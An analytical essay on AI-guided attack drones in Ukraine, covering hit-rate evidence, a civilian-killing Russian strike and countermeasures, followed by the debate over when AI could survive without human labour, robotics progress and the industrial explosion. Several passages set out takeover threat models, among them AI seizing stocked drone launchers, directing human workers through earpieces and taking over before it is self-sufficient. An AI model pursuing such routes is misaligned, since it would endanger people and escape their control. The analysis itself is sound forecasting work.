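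CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield in March 2025, mainly because the technology was not good enough. Software could recognise objects, follow them or navigate, but it did not usually find, choose and attack a target without help. A few months later, Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cited a finding by the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

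Chivers reports that by the end of 2025 one Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 terminal-guidance modules. The founder of another, X-Drone, said it had provided more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. Pilots still flew the large majority of drones by hand, and those drones caused most of the wounds.

AI guidance then spread to longer-range drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that it came into wide use on short-range quadcopters in 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in the spring of 2026, when these drones began hitting Russian supply convoys as far as about 150 miles behind the front. *Smart weapons*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants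 every drone at the front to have such software.

The Hornet is a small middle-strike drone that attacks by crashing into its target. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them against targets inside Russia in the three months to September 2026, or about 110 a day, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a report for the defence publisher Janes. Most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Schmidt's venture, now called Perennial Autonomy, makes the Hornet.

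Both the total and the statement about AI guidance come from one unnamed defence source. Readers cannot tell whether the source belongs to either the armed forces, which benefit if allies think them effective, or the maker, which benefits if buyers do. Rozouvan also quotes a Russian security source, via the state news agency Tass, as saying that most Ukrainian drones now fly autonomously. This is some corroboration, since an enemy has little reason to advertise Ukrainian technology, but the Russian source meant drones flying pre-programmed routes, which is much simpler than recognising a target.

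Janes's reference book lists autonomous detection, tracking and engagement among the Hornet's capabilities, but this does not mean that the 10,000 Hornets chose their own targets. The Ukrainian ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on every target. When Chivers was reporting, Schmidt's engineers had not programmed their weapons for full autonomy.

The numbers are also weak evidence of how much AI guidance has changed the war. *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, quotes an analyst who attributed part of Ukraine's improved position to better use of drones but much more to combining drones with infantry and artillery.

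### How far to trust the hit rates

The most widely repeated estimate is that AI guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. It comes from CSIS, which reports that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on it. Other estimates start from a different baseline or count different flights.

| Figure | Who supplied it | Their interest |
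|---|---|---|
| 10–20% without autonomous navigation, 70–80% with it | CSIS's interviewees in the Ukrainian military and drone companies | The companies sell the systems, and the military wants money and foreign support to buy them |
| 10–15% for most small drones flown by hand, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators who spoke to CSIS | No obvious reason to understate their own skill, though some reason to ask for better equipment |
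| Over 70% direct hits for the Bumblebee | The maker's sales pamphlet, which Chivers quotes | Selling the drone |

The gain depends heavily on which pilots the software replaces. It is about fivefold for an average crew, from about 15% to 75%. For a highly skilled pilot it is closer to a doubling, and Kirichenko gives the rise as 30–50% to around 80%. The software may therefore be most valuable for reducing training time. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

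Hit rates also depend on which flights count as attempts. The Bumblebee pamphlet gives hits "via autonomous terminal guidance", which probably leaves out drones that crashed or came under fire before they could lock on. Reported hit rates are far lower for drones that must cross a whole country's air defences. RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026) cites unnamed sources for a hit rate of 10–12% among Ukrainian long-range drones, against 3–5% for the Shahed, Russia's long-range attack drone of Iranian design. The outlet is Ukrainian, and the comparison favours Ukraine. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* reports that the share of Russian drones that hit reached 66% on one day in August 2025, so the two sources almost certainly define a hit differently.

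A hit is not always a success either. Nobody knew whether the Bumblebee at Borysivka had harmed anyone inside the warehouse, although the pilot expected the Russians to move. According to CSIS, the guidance systems of early 2025 could reliably guide a drone to a tank but not to its weak point. Ukrainian units also have an incentive to record hits. They earn points for every verified strike and exchange them for drones and other equipment, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*. Verification makes it harder to invent hits, but units get no reward for counting misses.

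None of these figures comes from a trial in which comparable crews attacked comparable targets with and without the software. The claim that AI guidance helps against jamming is still well supported, partly because Russian specialists thought so too. One wrote after studying the Bumblebee in 2025 that there were "no effective countermeasures against it". The size of the improvement is much less certain, and 70–80% is best treated as a figure for good conditions.

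### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a model aeroplane, dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. The shrapnel killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away and who died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

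The public first learned of AI's involvement on 24 August, when the New York Times published *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told Kramer that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. Once it was close, software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks.

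Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news outlet, lists the reasons for this conclusion. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The fatal one was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The lack of antennas and transmissions rules out a pilot steering by radio, but it does not show that software chose the target, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need to transmit either.

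The rest of the evidence came from the onboard computers, which were small commercial Nvidia models that sell for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said that the one in the Zaporizhzhia attack was not encrypted, so specialists could examine its contents. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could match with its camera view to stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that was only flying to a set of coordinates would not need such code.

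Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in tighter controls on the electronics that reach Russia. The Times reporters themselves photographed the computers inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. But Nvidia could not confirm what the software did, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

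It is also unclear what the software was doing in the final seconds. The drone may have locked on to a propane tank and then failed to find a clear path to it, or it may have hit the wall before selecting anything. In either case, it did not select the three people it killed. It could apparently recognise a propane tank but could not avoid a building. If the investigators are right, the drone still counts as an autonomous weapon system, because its operators chose only the petrol station and left the choice of object to software.

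Whether this was the first such case depends on what one counts. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report on Ukraine, told Kramer that it would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from earlier in 2026, had already concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, and it mentions civilian casualties without specifying deaths. The V2U lacked the parts needed for operator control. In Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, a Ukrainian developer describes even earlier fully autonomous attacks, near Bakhmut about two years before June 2026. He also says they happened during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which was in 2023, so at least one of his dates is wrong.

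Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing autonomous drones on petrol stations and military recruitment centres in the city. The tests began in May, according to Meduza. Ukraine has been testing its own self-targeting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, and by late August nobody had reported deaths from them.

Export controls did little to stop Russia from getting the computers. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but resellers elsewhere stock them. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a new Russian cruise missile. Its markings dated it to March 2025, well after the West imposed sweeping restrictions.

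### Why a strike needs so little dexterity

A one-way attack drone touches its target once and is destroyed, so it avoids the contact problems that robot hands have. Its explosive can damage the target even when the drone's aim is off by a fair amount. CSIS describes one Ukrainian targeting system as precise to about 90 centimetres, which is accurate enough to hit a lorry.

Training data are also much easier to get for drones than for robot hands. Armies record enormous amounts of video for their own purposes, and the Ukrainian ministry gives companies access to a training set of 5 million labelled frames, most of them from its combat software. Developers can also rely more on simulation, because it works better for flying than for handling objects. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had been "trained in virtual reality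 to track specific objects".

CSIS found that Ukrainian companies were training small models on small datasets and adapting open-source vision software so that everything would run on cheap chips onboard the drones. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that his system was very different from the AI in large data centres. Narrow lethal autonomy can therefore spread without the most advanced AI models or robot hands.

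### Five chances to hit once

A drone attack can also succeed when each drone is much less reliable than a repair robot would need to be. A repair fails if any essential step fails, but an attacker who sends several drones at one target may need only one to get through. If each drone independently hits with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 30% hit rate, the chance that at least one of five drones hits is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

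| Chance that one drone hits | Chance that at least one of five hits | Drones needed for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 56% | 15 |
| 30% | 83% | 7 |
| 75% | 99.9% | 2 |

CSIS also found that drones with autonomous navigation often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with its hit rates. If each drone has a 15% chance of hitting, eight or nine drones have a 73–77% chance of at least one hit, about the same as a single drone with a 75% chance. However, both findings may well come from the same interviews.

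AI guidance therefore mainly reduces the number of drones and crews needed to destroy a target. An army with plenty of cheap drones could already destroy many targets by trying repeatedly. Heavily jammed targets are an exception, because if a jammer stops every radio-controlled drone, sending more of them achieves nothing.

The calculation fails in other cases too, again because drones often miss together. Fog can blind every camera in a group. Drones running the same software tend to attack the same decoy, and an error in a stored map may send all of them to the wrong place. Suppose that drones hit 60% of the time on clear days and never in fog, and that half the days are foggy. The average hit rate is still 30%, but five drones launched on a random day now have only a 49% chance of hitting at least once, and on a foggy day launching fifty instead of five would not help.

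Russian Shahed raids show how large such shared effects can be. The Institute for Science and International Security found that 40–50% of the drones typically hit in raids of 100 to 200 a day. If each of 150 drones had an independent 45% chance of hitting, a raid's hit rate would rarely fall outside 37–53%. The actual rate ranged from 5% to 66%. It was lowest in some of the largest raids and those that went deepest into Ukraine, so the same causes were evidently stopping many drones at once. Most Shaheds find their targets differently from a Hornet, but weather and air defences affect both.

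Earlier strikes can also make later ones more likely to succeed. Chivers describes an attack on a howitzer under a log roof in which the first drone set fire to the camouflage netting and the second broke through the roof, so that a third could fly in. Software also speeds up learning, because developers who find the cause of a miss can update every drone of that type.

### Failures and countermeasures

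Soldiers have covered roads with nets and vehicles with cages, which work against any drone, however it steers. They can also shoot drones down, though drones are small and fast. In April 2025, Bumblebees attacked a Russian armoured vehicle that had a jammer and was so heavily protected that Chivers compares it to a porcupine. The vehicle kept moving after the first hit and stopped after the second.

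Other defences target the software. Both armies set out inflatable tanks and fake guns, which CSIS lists among the main difficulties for automatic target recognition, along with fog, rain, snow, darkness and crowded city streets. CSIS also says AI can see through some decoys and camouflage that fool people. Both can be true because each side keeps finding new disguises, and developers have to retrain their models on new footage to keep up. A model that works well in spring may be easy to fool by autumn.

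Some weaknesses are more basic. The early Bumblebees had no night cameras, and a Russian analyst thought they were poorly protected against the weather. Ukrainian officials said that several of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia did not explode. The ministry's recognition system detects only 70% of the enemy equipment in its video feeds. That figure does not show how often the system mistakes a farm lorry for a military one, which is the more important error for civilians.

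A captain who brings new technology into one of Ukraine's most advanced brigades told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This is probably compatible with a hit rate of 70–80%, because a skilled pilot with a clear signal can still choose a better angle or notice that something is wrong, while the software does better when the signal is poor or the pilot is a beginner. The captain thought that weapons able to identify and rank many kinds of target on their own were still a long way off. Autonomous drones of the kind investigators describe in Zaporizhzhia only need to recognise one type of object in a place that people have chosen.

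None of these limits comes from weak robot hands.

### The work people still do

The autonomous part of a strike lasts seconds or minutes, and people do nearly all the work that comes before it. Workers build the airframes and fit the electronics. CSIS found that adding one company's targeting kit to a new type of drone took several weeks to a month of manual adjustment. Soldiers carry the drones to a launch site, charge the batteries and attach the explosives. Even the Bumblebee, which the captain praised as ready to use out of the box, needs a crew to attach the explosives.

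Planning a strike can take more work than flying the drone. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, told CSIS that he received a 15-to-20-page document for each mission, with satellite images, air defence positions and a minute-by-minute plan. A route may contain more than 1,000 points. AI systems could take over much of this desk work without any robots.

Approving targets does not require hands either, but Ukrainian crews still do it because commanders and engineers want a person to be responsible, and because people catch some of the software's mistakes. After a strike, someone usually watches the video from a second drone to see what happened.

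Automation has already reduced the number of people needed during flight. Chivers watched crews train with Pasika, a system that lets one pilot have dozens of drones take off, fly to a waiting area and hover there. The pilots then took over for the attack. Other crews work far from their drones. In one test, a team flew a Bumblebee over the internet and hit a Russian van from about 300 miles away, but a ground crew outside Kharkiv had to release the drone first.

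Most of the remaining physical labour is manipulation, which robots still do poorly, but this limits a single attack very little because people can do the work weeks in advance. Chivers mentions the possibility of storing quadcopters in boxes near the front, from which one operator, human or AI, could launch many at once. A long campaign would need continuing labour. Each Hornet is destroyed when it strikes, so at 110 a day a stock of 10,000 would last three months unless people kept building more. Drones that drop bombs and return would last longer, but somebody would have to recharge, reload and repair them. An AI system that gained control of stocked launchers could therefore start an attack without dexterous robots, but it would need human workers to keep attacking.

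## The dispute over when AI could survive without people

Some AI safety researchers worry about AI systems that could do without human workers. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, proposed this self-sufficiency as a milestone for forecasters and thought it more likely than not by early 2036. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives a median date of about 2076. Much of the forty-year gap comes from their different beliefs about robots.

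### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips the AI systems run on and the industry that makes and powers those chips. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centres. At first, the AI systems could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. In the longer run, they would need new sources of energy and raw materials, and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

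Capable AI systems and robots could survive without people only if people had already installed them in the right places. If humans were still doing the physical work at power stations when they died, even a very capable AI might not be able to build robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed.

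The point at which AI could survive without people matters because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. Cotra thinks they might still take over before then, while people are doing essential work.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defines three thresholds by what would happen to a sector's output if its people or its machines disappeared. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

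| Threshold | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines could produce at least something without people | Removing the people cuts output by 98% instead of 100% |
| Parity | Removing the machines would hurt more than removing the people | Removing the people cuts output by 60%, removing the machines by 90% |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would raise output | Output rises by 5% without people |

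Cotra argues that no major economic sector has ever reached adequacy. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Chess, by contrast, is past supremacy because a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program.

She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants. When she wrote, she thought AI agents left to do research alone would probably get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been totally shocked if they had already reached adequacy. She expected research adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would probably need far less data to learn physical skills. Production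 would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

Barely self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy in AI production. Slow robots might be enough for that, but production eventually stops if there is an essential job, such as an unfamiliar repair, that no robot can do.

### Two forecasts

Cotra and Lee debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk magazine in 2026. Lee gave a median of 50 years for self-sufficient AI, with a less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does. That leaves a 30–40% chance that it happens more than 50 years from now. Lee is therefore fairly confident that it will not happen soon, but very unsure when it will.

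Lee reasons from machines that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of maintenance costs, engineering work and thin profits. Once a humanoid prototype had all the necessary abilities, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots he thinks are needed to replace human labour.

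Cotra's forecast also includes a path that does not require humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Evidence about robot hands has little bearing on this path, so even a long stagnation in robotics would not bring Cotra's estimate all the way down to Lee's.

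### Bad bodies or bad brains

Cotra and Lee agree that the humanoids on sale are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects they mainly lack intelligence, which she thinks was also the main problem with driverless cars. Lee puts more weight on the limitations of their hands, batteries and durability. If Cotra is right, a software update could make thousands of existing robots useful.

Experiments from the autumn of 2026 test this fairly directly, because researchers changed the AI model and kept the robot the same. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let general language models control robot arms in RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks. The models had no robot training and had to choose every target position for the grippers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.88% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, released about five months later, succeeded 22.48% of the time and ranked above all 40 specialised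 robot models on the public leaderboard. That ranking is somewhat unfair because the language models received written task descriptions that the specialised models did not, but this does not affect the comparison between the two OpenAI models.

Astra scored only 4% on tasks that require precision, and it never successfully inserted tubes into a rack. The best specialised model did so 59% of the time, so the simulated robot was physically capable of it. Both Astra's gains and this failure therefore support Cotra's view that control is the main problem. But simulated arms do not wear out or overheat, so these results have no bearing on Lee's concern about durability.

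*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models on six tasks with a real two-armed robot. The models had up to 40 actions per attempt and earned partial credit for unfinished tasks. The best scored 48%, mostly from partial credit. Stacking bowls most clearly showed intelligence making up for poor sensing. A bowl's rim is so thin that the gripper's reading was the same whether it had caught the rim or closed on nothing. The five stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl, and each completed the task in at least 70% of attempts. The four weaker models often misread the gripper, and each completed the task in at most 25% of attempts.

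The robot's body still made the task harder, because its arms had to stretch almost fully to reach some bottles and its wrists had limited tilt. In 180 attempts, the models stood one bottle upright six times and never stood up two. Google's Gemini 4 Argon sometimes took so long to reason while holding an arm in a strained position that the arm overheated.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) shows how much easier simulation can be than controlling real robots. It reports that Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo after studying demonstrations and receiving up to ten times the usual number of steps. On eight real robot set-ups, safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time prevented Astra from simply trying again. It did well at picking things up from a table but struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long jobs. Leet and colleagues report that Zhang's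 team stopped its own physical tests after 33 trials because Astra's unsafe commands kept damaging the hardware.

Cotra therefore has the better case on what has held robots back so far. But these experiments don't establish whether today's robot bodies are good enough for AI to survive without people, because they lasted minutes and people repaired whatever broke.

### Brooks's case against today's humanoids

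Brooks's complaint that video doesn't record touch applies to Figure and Tesla, which in 2025 were planning to teach their humanoids largely from video of people at work. The companies are counting on what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the bitter lesson, that general methods with enough computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Brooks replies that even image recognition relied on human knowledge, since it used a network structure modelled on animal vision.

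Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. A typical robot model maps current sensor readings to an immediate action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He argues that nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industry. The two-fingered gripper of the 1960s is still the standard robot hand. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, which means late 2035 at the earliest. He has built humanoids since 1992, and his present company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has unusual experience and a commercial interest in the answer.

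Parts of Brooks's argument have since weakened. Robots without force sensors completed many of the "Olympic" tasks that he had cited as a challenge, though slowly and unreliably. A robot without touch can also check its grip on a bowl by lifting it. Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk debate, said some people reply to Brooks that robots could combine pressure sensors with infrared, just as driverless cars use lidar to make up for cameras being worse than human eyes. Pairing a language model that plans with a second model that moves the robot also partly provides the planning he found missing.

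Brooks's forecast has already failed if CATL's humanoids, which plug in connectors, pay for themselves and if that work counts as minimal dexterity. But those robots repeat one job on one production line, and Brooks is criticizing the idea of a humanoid that can step into any manual job. His point about how long robot fingers last has held up best, because success rates over a few dozen attempts cannot refute it.

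### Robots that repair robots

Lee's main worry about robot bodies is maintenance. He imagines a robot that works for a week, then has to go back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A human body can work for decades and repairs minor damage itself, such as a cut finger.

How much this matters depends on how often robots break down and how long repairs take. Suppose a robot runs for 20 hours a day and breaks down once a week, after 140 hours of work. A person could fix it in five hours, but another robot would need 50. Repairs would then take up 36% of all the robots' labour, not counting the work of making spare parts. If each repair took 140 hours, no labour would be left for other work. If the robots broke down only once a year, 50-hour repairs would take up less than 1% of their labour.

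Durable robots could therefore get by with clumsy hands. Lee thinks large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids with "crappy hands" could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. But people would have to redesign the machines in advance, and the robots would still need to handle breakdowns nobody had planned for.

### The knowledge inside chip factories

Even perfect robots would have to know what to do. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Much of this knowledge is tacit, learned by doing and hard to write down.

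Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this work before then, because chip production is already a bottleneck for AI companies and automating it would be profitable. She adds that more intelligent systems could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would be so profitable. He suspects that factories have already automated most routine work and keep people on mainly to fix machines.

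Cotra's first reply works only if AI systems have been doing the work for some time before the people disappear. Lee's thought experiment is a better guide to what would happen if an AI system acted early, while human technicians still had most of the knowledge. Cotra's second reply does not require that earlier experience, but the AI systems would still need time and working equipment, since a wrong setting can ruin a batch of chips.

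Chip factories may also be easier to automate than the companies that supply them. Collier pointed out that the factories depend on thousands of suppliers, many of which have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover these remaining jobs, by analogy with language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. Her answer on tacit knowledge therefore depends on how well robots can manipulate objects and transfer skills from one task to another.

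### Thousands of people or tens of millions

AI systems that need a few people are far closer to independence than systems that need a large part of the workforce. Cotra suggests an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and take instructions from the AI through earpieces. Robots would do nearly everything else. Lee agrees that AI could direct willing people in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but thinks AI would need many more of them.

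His reason is that people have to be where the work is. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that its robots cannot do, that person has to be in Chile. A worker who climbs a telephone pole or crawls under a building to connect a fibre-optic cable also has to be on site. He once suggested a figure of tens of millions of people, but later said he did not know whether it would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

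Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. If the number is 30 million and machines take over 99% of their work, the rest would still be 300,000 full-time jobs. Reducing that to 3,000 would require automating 99.99% of the work. Lee's point about geography implies a higher number, because a part-time job in a remote place still takes a whole person. But AI systems that wanted only to survive could abandon many products that today's economy makes for people, and a smaller AI population would need less of everything.

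Nobody has measured this. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how many people it needs each year. Lee would track the share of new robots that are humanoid. He expects companies to combine specialised machines with a few human helpers because that is cheaper. Industry could then become highly productive but always need some people. If companies instead bought humanoids to replace a growing share of workers, he would move towards Cotra's view.

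### Would smarter AI solve robotics?

Cotra expects AI research to speed up first and robotics to follow. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that the need for physical experiments would still slow robotics down. An automated researcher can test a new language model entirely inside a computer, but has to test a new robot controller on robots, where mistakes take time and money. Robot hands would also be weak even with perfect control. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow Dexterous Hand can carry 4. Better artificial muscles and touch sensors require new materials, and simulation is a poor way to learn how a sensor holds up after a month of hard use.

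A reader of the article replied that people can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so an AI system much more intelligent than people should manage this too, without first inventing better robot-learning methods. This is a good answer to the shortage of data. It means that such a system could do at least roughly what people can do today with the same remote-controlled robots. But the hardware would still limit it, because a robot hand that can carry only 4 kilograms cannot lift a 15-kilogram part, however well it is controlled.

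Remote control could also help settle whether robots are limited more by their hardware or by the intelligence controlling them. Researchers could ask skilled people to run part of a power station for a month using only remotely controlled robots. Any job the operators failed at would probably require better hardware, however intelligent AI became.

Current models do not yet learn as quickly as this reply assumes. Zhang and colleagues found that showing Astra one demonstration of a task lowered its overall success rate. Studying a full set of demonstrations raised its success rate on four simulated humanoid tasks from 71% to 91%, but *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that such gains carried over poorly to other tasks.

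More intelligent systems would probably need fewer experiments, and they could run many at once, for example by testing a hundred robot hand designs in the same month. But a month-long wear test still takes a month unless engineers find a reliable way to speed up the wear. Much smarter AI would therefore probably shorten the software delay a great deal and the hardware delay by less.

### How fast robots are improving

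METR measures AI progress on software tasks by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system can complete half the time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every four months since 2023. It attributes the growth partly to abundant data and to test environments that developers can easily copy and reset. Robotics has less data, and its physical test environments are harder to copy and reset.

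METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons in software and reasoning were doubling every two to six months, while those for Tesla's driver-assistance software took about 20 months to double. The comparison did not include robot manipulation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) calls robotics a promising field for measuring time horizons but warns that the time a task takes a person may not be the best yardstick. Lighting a match takes a person seconds but is very hard for a robot, while some robots can patrol a building for an hour.

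Success rates offer another way to measure progress. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 395,092 attempts by 44 robot-control models on four simulated benchmarks. It measures a model's ability by its odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A model that succeeds half the time has odds of 1 to 1, and doubling the odds raises its success rate to 67%. A 99.9% success rate requires odds of 999 to 1, about ten doublings from 1 to 1. How long this would take depends heavily on which trend one extends.

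| Trend | Odds double about every | Time from 50% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Best models before June 2026 | 21 months | 17 years |
| All models, December 2022 to October 2026 | 8.5 months | 7 years |
| Best models since June 2026 | 2 months | 20 months |

The last column only extends each trend and is not a forecast by Yang and colleagues. The fastest trend rests on less than half a year of results. All the results come from simulation, and even there, small changes can affect performance. On one benchmark, randomising the scene cut the success rate from 50% to 8%.

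Still, the speed-up is visible without converting scores to odds. The best average score on RoboDojo doubled from 21% to 42% within four months of the benchmark's release, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65% in November. In physical tests, Leet and colleagues found that the best scores on their real robot doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. That trend cannot last, because a score of 48% can double only once. The fastest model in October also completed 54 steps an hour, compared with 12 for the fastest in July.

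### Other dated forecasts

Forecasts about robots often sound alike but use very different criteria. On the forecasting site Metaculus, one question is whether "a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks via video" will "be priced under $20,000 USD" before 2030. In mid-2026, 112 forecasters put the chance at 74%. The criteria include no minimum success rate. Many robots already cost less than $20,000, and Generalist's August model attempts tasks after one demonstration, so a robot could meet the criteria and still be useless in a power station.

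| Event | Forecast | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The best model succeeds at least half the time on 90% of RoboDojo's simulated tasks | Around September 2027 | Yang and colleagues |
| A general-purpose robot that learns from video costs under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 | Metaculus |
| A humanoid with minimal dexterity makes a profit | After September 2035 | Brooks |
| Self-sufficient AI exists | More likely than not by early 2036 | Cotra |
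| Self-sufficient AI exists | Under 10% by 2046, median 2076 | Lee, in Cotra and Lee |

Of these forecasts, only the two about self-sufficient AI clearly conflict. Robots could master RoboDojo in 2027 and sell for $20,000 in 2029, and Brooks and Lee could still both be right.

Investment is another poor guide to what robots can do. The annual State of AI Report predicted that funding for humanoids would dry up as companies failed to find customers. Instead it roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* says the doubts about customers may still prove right, but investors put money in without waiting to find out.

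### Does the record on AI software carry over?

Forecasters, including Cotra, have repeatedly underestimated AI software. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that she published "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)" in March 2026 because forecasts she had made in January were already starting to come true. If robots mainly lack good software, forecasts of robot progress may be too slow for the same reason.

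There is already some evidence of this. Yang and colleagues fitted a trend line to the record-setting robot models released before May 2026. The eight models that set records in the following six months had, on average, about twice the predicted odds of success. General language models with no robot training also rose from near the bottom of the rankings to near the top in five months, so unexpected advances in AI software now improve robots directly.

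Experience with machines in everyday use suggests slower progress. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's driving software handled 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to predict when it would reach 99.99%. That proved very hard, and deploying the cars in large numbers then took further years. Lee himself expected too much of delivery robots. In both cases the machine could do the basic job well before it was reliable, cheap and common.

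The software record is therefore a reason to expect capable robot control sooner than most people think, probably well before Brooks and Lee expect useful humanoids. It is much weaker evidence of how long motors and fingers will last, or how soon machines will replace the last technicians in mines and chip factories. Cotra's ten-year timeline also requires durable hardware and the replacement of those technicians. Lee's 50-year median, however, looks too long if it depends on robot control staying as poor as it was before mid-2026.

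## How fast robots could be built once they work

A robot that can do any manual job is of little use to an AI system if only a few thousand exist. Lee thinks replacing human labour would take hundreds of millions of robots, and by late 2026 companies had built only tens of thousands of humanoids. If software able to handle any object arrived tomorrow and ran on robots much like today's, the wait for enough robots would depend mainly on how long the number of robots in the world takes to double (the robot doubling time).

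### The industrial explosion

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, tries to estimate this doubling time in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it describes as a rough research note. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It is the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research. Many routes to AI takeover involve AI systems controlling new physical infrastructure, so Forethought thinks a faster industrial explosion could make a takeover possible sooner.

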